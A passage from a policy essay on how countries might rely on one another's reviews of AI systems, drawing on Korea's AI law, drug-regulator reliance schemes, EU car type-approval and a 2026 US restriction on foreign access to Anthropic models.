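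The provider of a high-impact system must manage its risks, keep people in charge of it, explain its results as far as technically possible and document these measures. The provider does not need approval before releasing the system. The ministry confirms only whether these duties apply, not whether the system is safe.

A company selling software that shortlists job applicants might argue to the ministry that the software is not high-impact because a recruiter makes the final choice. If the ministry agrees, the company can sell it with more confidence. But a company that expects an unwelcome answer has little reason to ask, so the ministry will hear mainly from careful companies and must find the others through complaints and inspections. The EU makes providers register when they claim a similar exemption, so its officials at least have a list to check.

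The ministry can investigate a violation and order the company to correct it. Fines cannot exceed 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year. The law also requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and to send the ministry the results. These duties can apply to foreign companies. However, a Korean official who received results from a Californian developer would have little chance of repeating the tests without the developer's help.

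### How reliance works for medicines

Drug regulators have had the same difficulty for decades. The World Health Organization (WHO) has estimated that only about 30 percent have the capacity to do their job properly. Many therefore practise reliance, which means accepting another country's assessment in place of their own.

Singapore offers drug companies several review routes. A full review of a new drug takes about 270 working days. If at least two of five foreign regulators that Singapore trusts have already approved the drug, the company can use a shorter route that takes about 60 working days. It must submit the full assessment report from one of those regulators, and Singapore's scientists check whether the conclusions also hold for local patients and conditions. Singapore still makes its own decision and can refuse the drug.

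The WHO evaluates some important medicines for countries with fewer scientists. If the manufacturer agrees, the WHO shares its confidential reports with the national regulator, which aims to decide within 90 days. A regulator with five reviewers can then spend its time on questions that only it can answer, such as whether local clinics can keep the medicine cold.

Reliance also spreads mistakes. If the FDA had relied on European decisions in 1960, Americans could have bought thalidomide. Even a rule requiring two foreign approvals would not have stopped it, because several European countries already allowed its sale. A second review adds protection only if it could have reached a different conclusion from the first. If two regulators each miss a danger 20 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 4 percent of the time. If the second merely reads the first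 one's report, the figure stays close to 20 percent.

### One country's approval of a car

EU law makes reliance compulsory for cars. A manufacturer chooses one national authority to approve a new model, and every other EU country must accept the certificate. This avoids 27 sets of crash tests, but manufacturers can look for the least demanding authority.

The system failed badly over diesel emissions. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed cars to reduce pollution only when they detected a test. About 8.5 million of these cars were in Europe, where national authorities had approved them. In 2018 the EU kept mutual acceptance but gave the Commission power to test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and impose fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle.

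New technology gets more cautious treatment. When a feature does not fit existing rules, a national authority can grant a provisional approval if the manufacturer shows that the feature is at least as safe as the rules require. That approval is valid only in the authority's own country, though other countries may choose to accept it. Approval for the whole EU requires a Commission decision, on which national governments vote.

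Tesla used this procedure for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver remains responsible. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it in 2026. Other EU countries could use the Dutch evidence and experience without having to follow the decision. A Finnish regulator, for example, could reasonably ask how the system performs on icy roads before accepting tests done mainly elsewhere.

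### What reliance would require for AI

A country that relies on another's review of an AI model needs to know exactly what the reviewers tested. A British report on a model in March may not apply to the version on sale in June, or to a local company's product that connects the model to banking software. The report needs to identify the version tested, the tools the model could use, the safeguards in place and the number of attempts at each task.

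The tests would also have to be comparable. Several governments with AI institutes formed an international network in 2024. In its first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined the same models and found that small differences in method could change the results. Kenya, a founding member, would also want to know whether safeguards that work in English work in Swahili.

A country with no testers of its own would currently struggle even to obtain other countries' results. CAISI has stopped publishing its reports, and the British institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Under the WHO's arrangement for medicines, the developer consents to sharing and the relying government promises to keep the report confidential. Sensitive AI findings could be shared in the same way, though governments would probably share details of a dangerous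 capability less widely than those of a new HIV drug.

Regulators can take a long time to trust each other. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of drug factories. The arrangement was not fully in operation for human medicines until 2019, after each side had examined how the other's inspectors worked. AI institutes are only a few years old and have no comparable record.

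CAISI has another problem as a reviewer for other countries. NIST lists among its duties protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. CAISI's scientists may be honest, but a foreign regulator would have to consider that the same body tests American models and argues against restrictions on them. Foreign regulators can quickly stop accepting a respected reviewer's word, as they did with the FAA after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

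### Users abroad and the June directive

Countries that depend on American models are already subject to American decisions about them. When the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, a company in Toronto or Nairobi lost access even though its own government had made no finding about the models. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Legion, a legal technology company that sued over the directive, said its business was significantly affected when its Canadian teams lost access.

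These users had less influence over the decision than Americans did, because they could not vote for the government that made it and their regulators had no formal part in it. A country that relies on FDA reviews can still approve a drug the FDA has refused, and may find a company willing to sell it. But a government that considered Fable 5 safe could not restore the service, because it runs on Anthropic's servers.

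The disruption affected American users only because Anthropic could not tell who was a foreign national. HSF Kramer notes that the company has since changed its privacy policy so that it can collect information on citizenship. Next time, it might be able to keep a model running for Americans and cut off everyone else. The US government would then face much less pressure at home to lift the restriction quickly.

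Reddy argues in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that American control over access strengthens the case for AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to use AI without another government's permission. Very few countries can afford to train a frontier model, but a cheaper precaution is to keep an open-weight model ready on local computers, where no foreign government can switch it off. The country would then have to maintain the safeguards itself.

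### Different rules or common ones

Variation between countries lets governments learn from each other. If South Korea leaves classification to companies while the EU requires them to register, researchers can compare how many risky systems each approach misses. Independent regulators can also catch what others overlook, while a single world regulator's mistakes would apply everywhere. American regulators caught Volkswagen's emissions cheating, and foreign authorities grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did.

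People in different countries may also want different things from AI, even when they agree on the facts. One country may accept facial recognition in public places to catch more criminals, while another may decide that the loss of privacy is too great, and laboratory tests cannot settle that disagreement. But an appeal to local values can protect a government from criticism, for example when China requires chatbots to avoid politically sensitive answers.

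The argument from experiment is much weaker for rare disasters. Countries could follow different rules for ten years without a catastrophe and still not know which rules had reduced the risk. A failed experiment may also harm other countries, for example if one government lets a company publish a dangerous model's weights.

Separate reviews also use up scarce specialists. If 20 countries each assigned ten people to test the same model, they would need 200, about twice the British institute's technical staff. Developers would have to answer similar questions 20 times and might delay a useful model until the slowest country had finished. Adding regulators also raises the chance that at least one wrongly refuses a safe model. If five regulators each had an independent 10 percent chance of doing so, that chance would be 41 percent (1 − 0.9^5).

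The case for common rules depends on which countries would be harmed. Software that rejects job applicants unfairly mostly harms people in the country that allowed it, and that country can change its rules after seeing the results. A model that can attack computer networks on its own can harm countries that never approved it, so they have a stronger claim to a common minimum standard.

Governments are still far from agreeing on one. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to reach a deal on AI in 2027, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives the principle he hopes other countries will support, that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Like the Rio Declaration's version of the precautionary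 principle, the principle does not specify who must prove what, so a country could sign up to it and still let developers decide whether their models are under control.

Sharing test results would be an easier first step, because governments can exchange evidence without agreeing on how much risk to accept. Two governments could read the same report on a model's hacking ability, and one could allow the model's release while the other restricted access to people defending computer networks.
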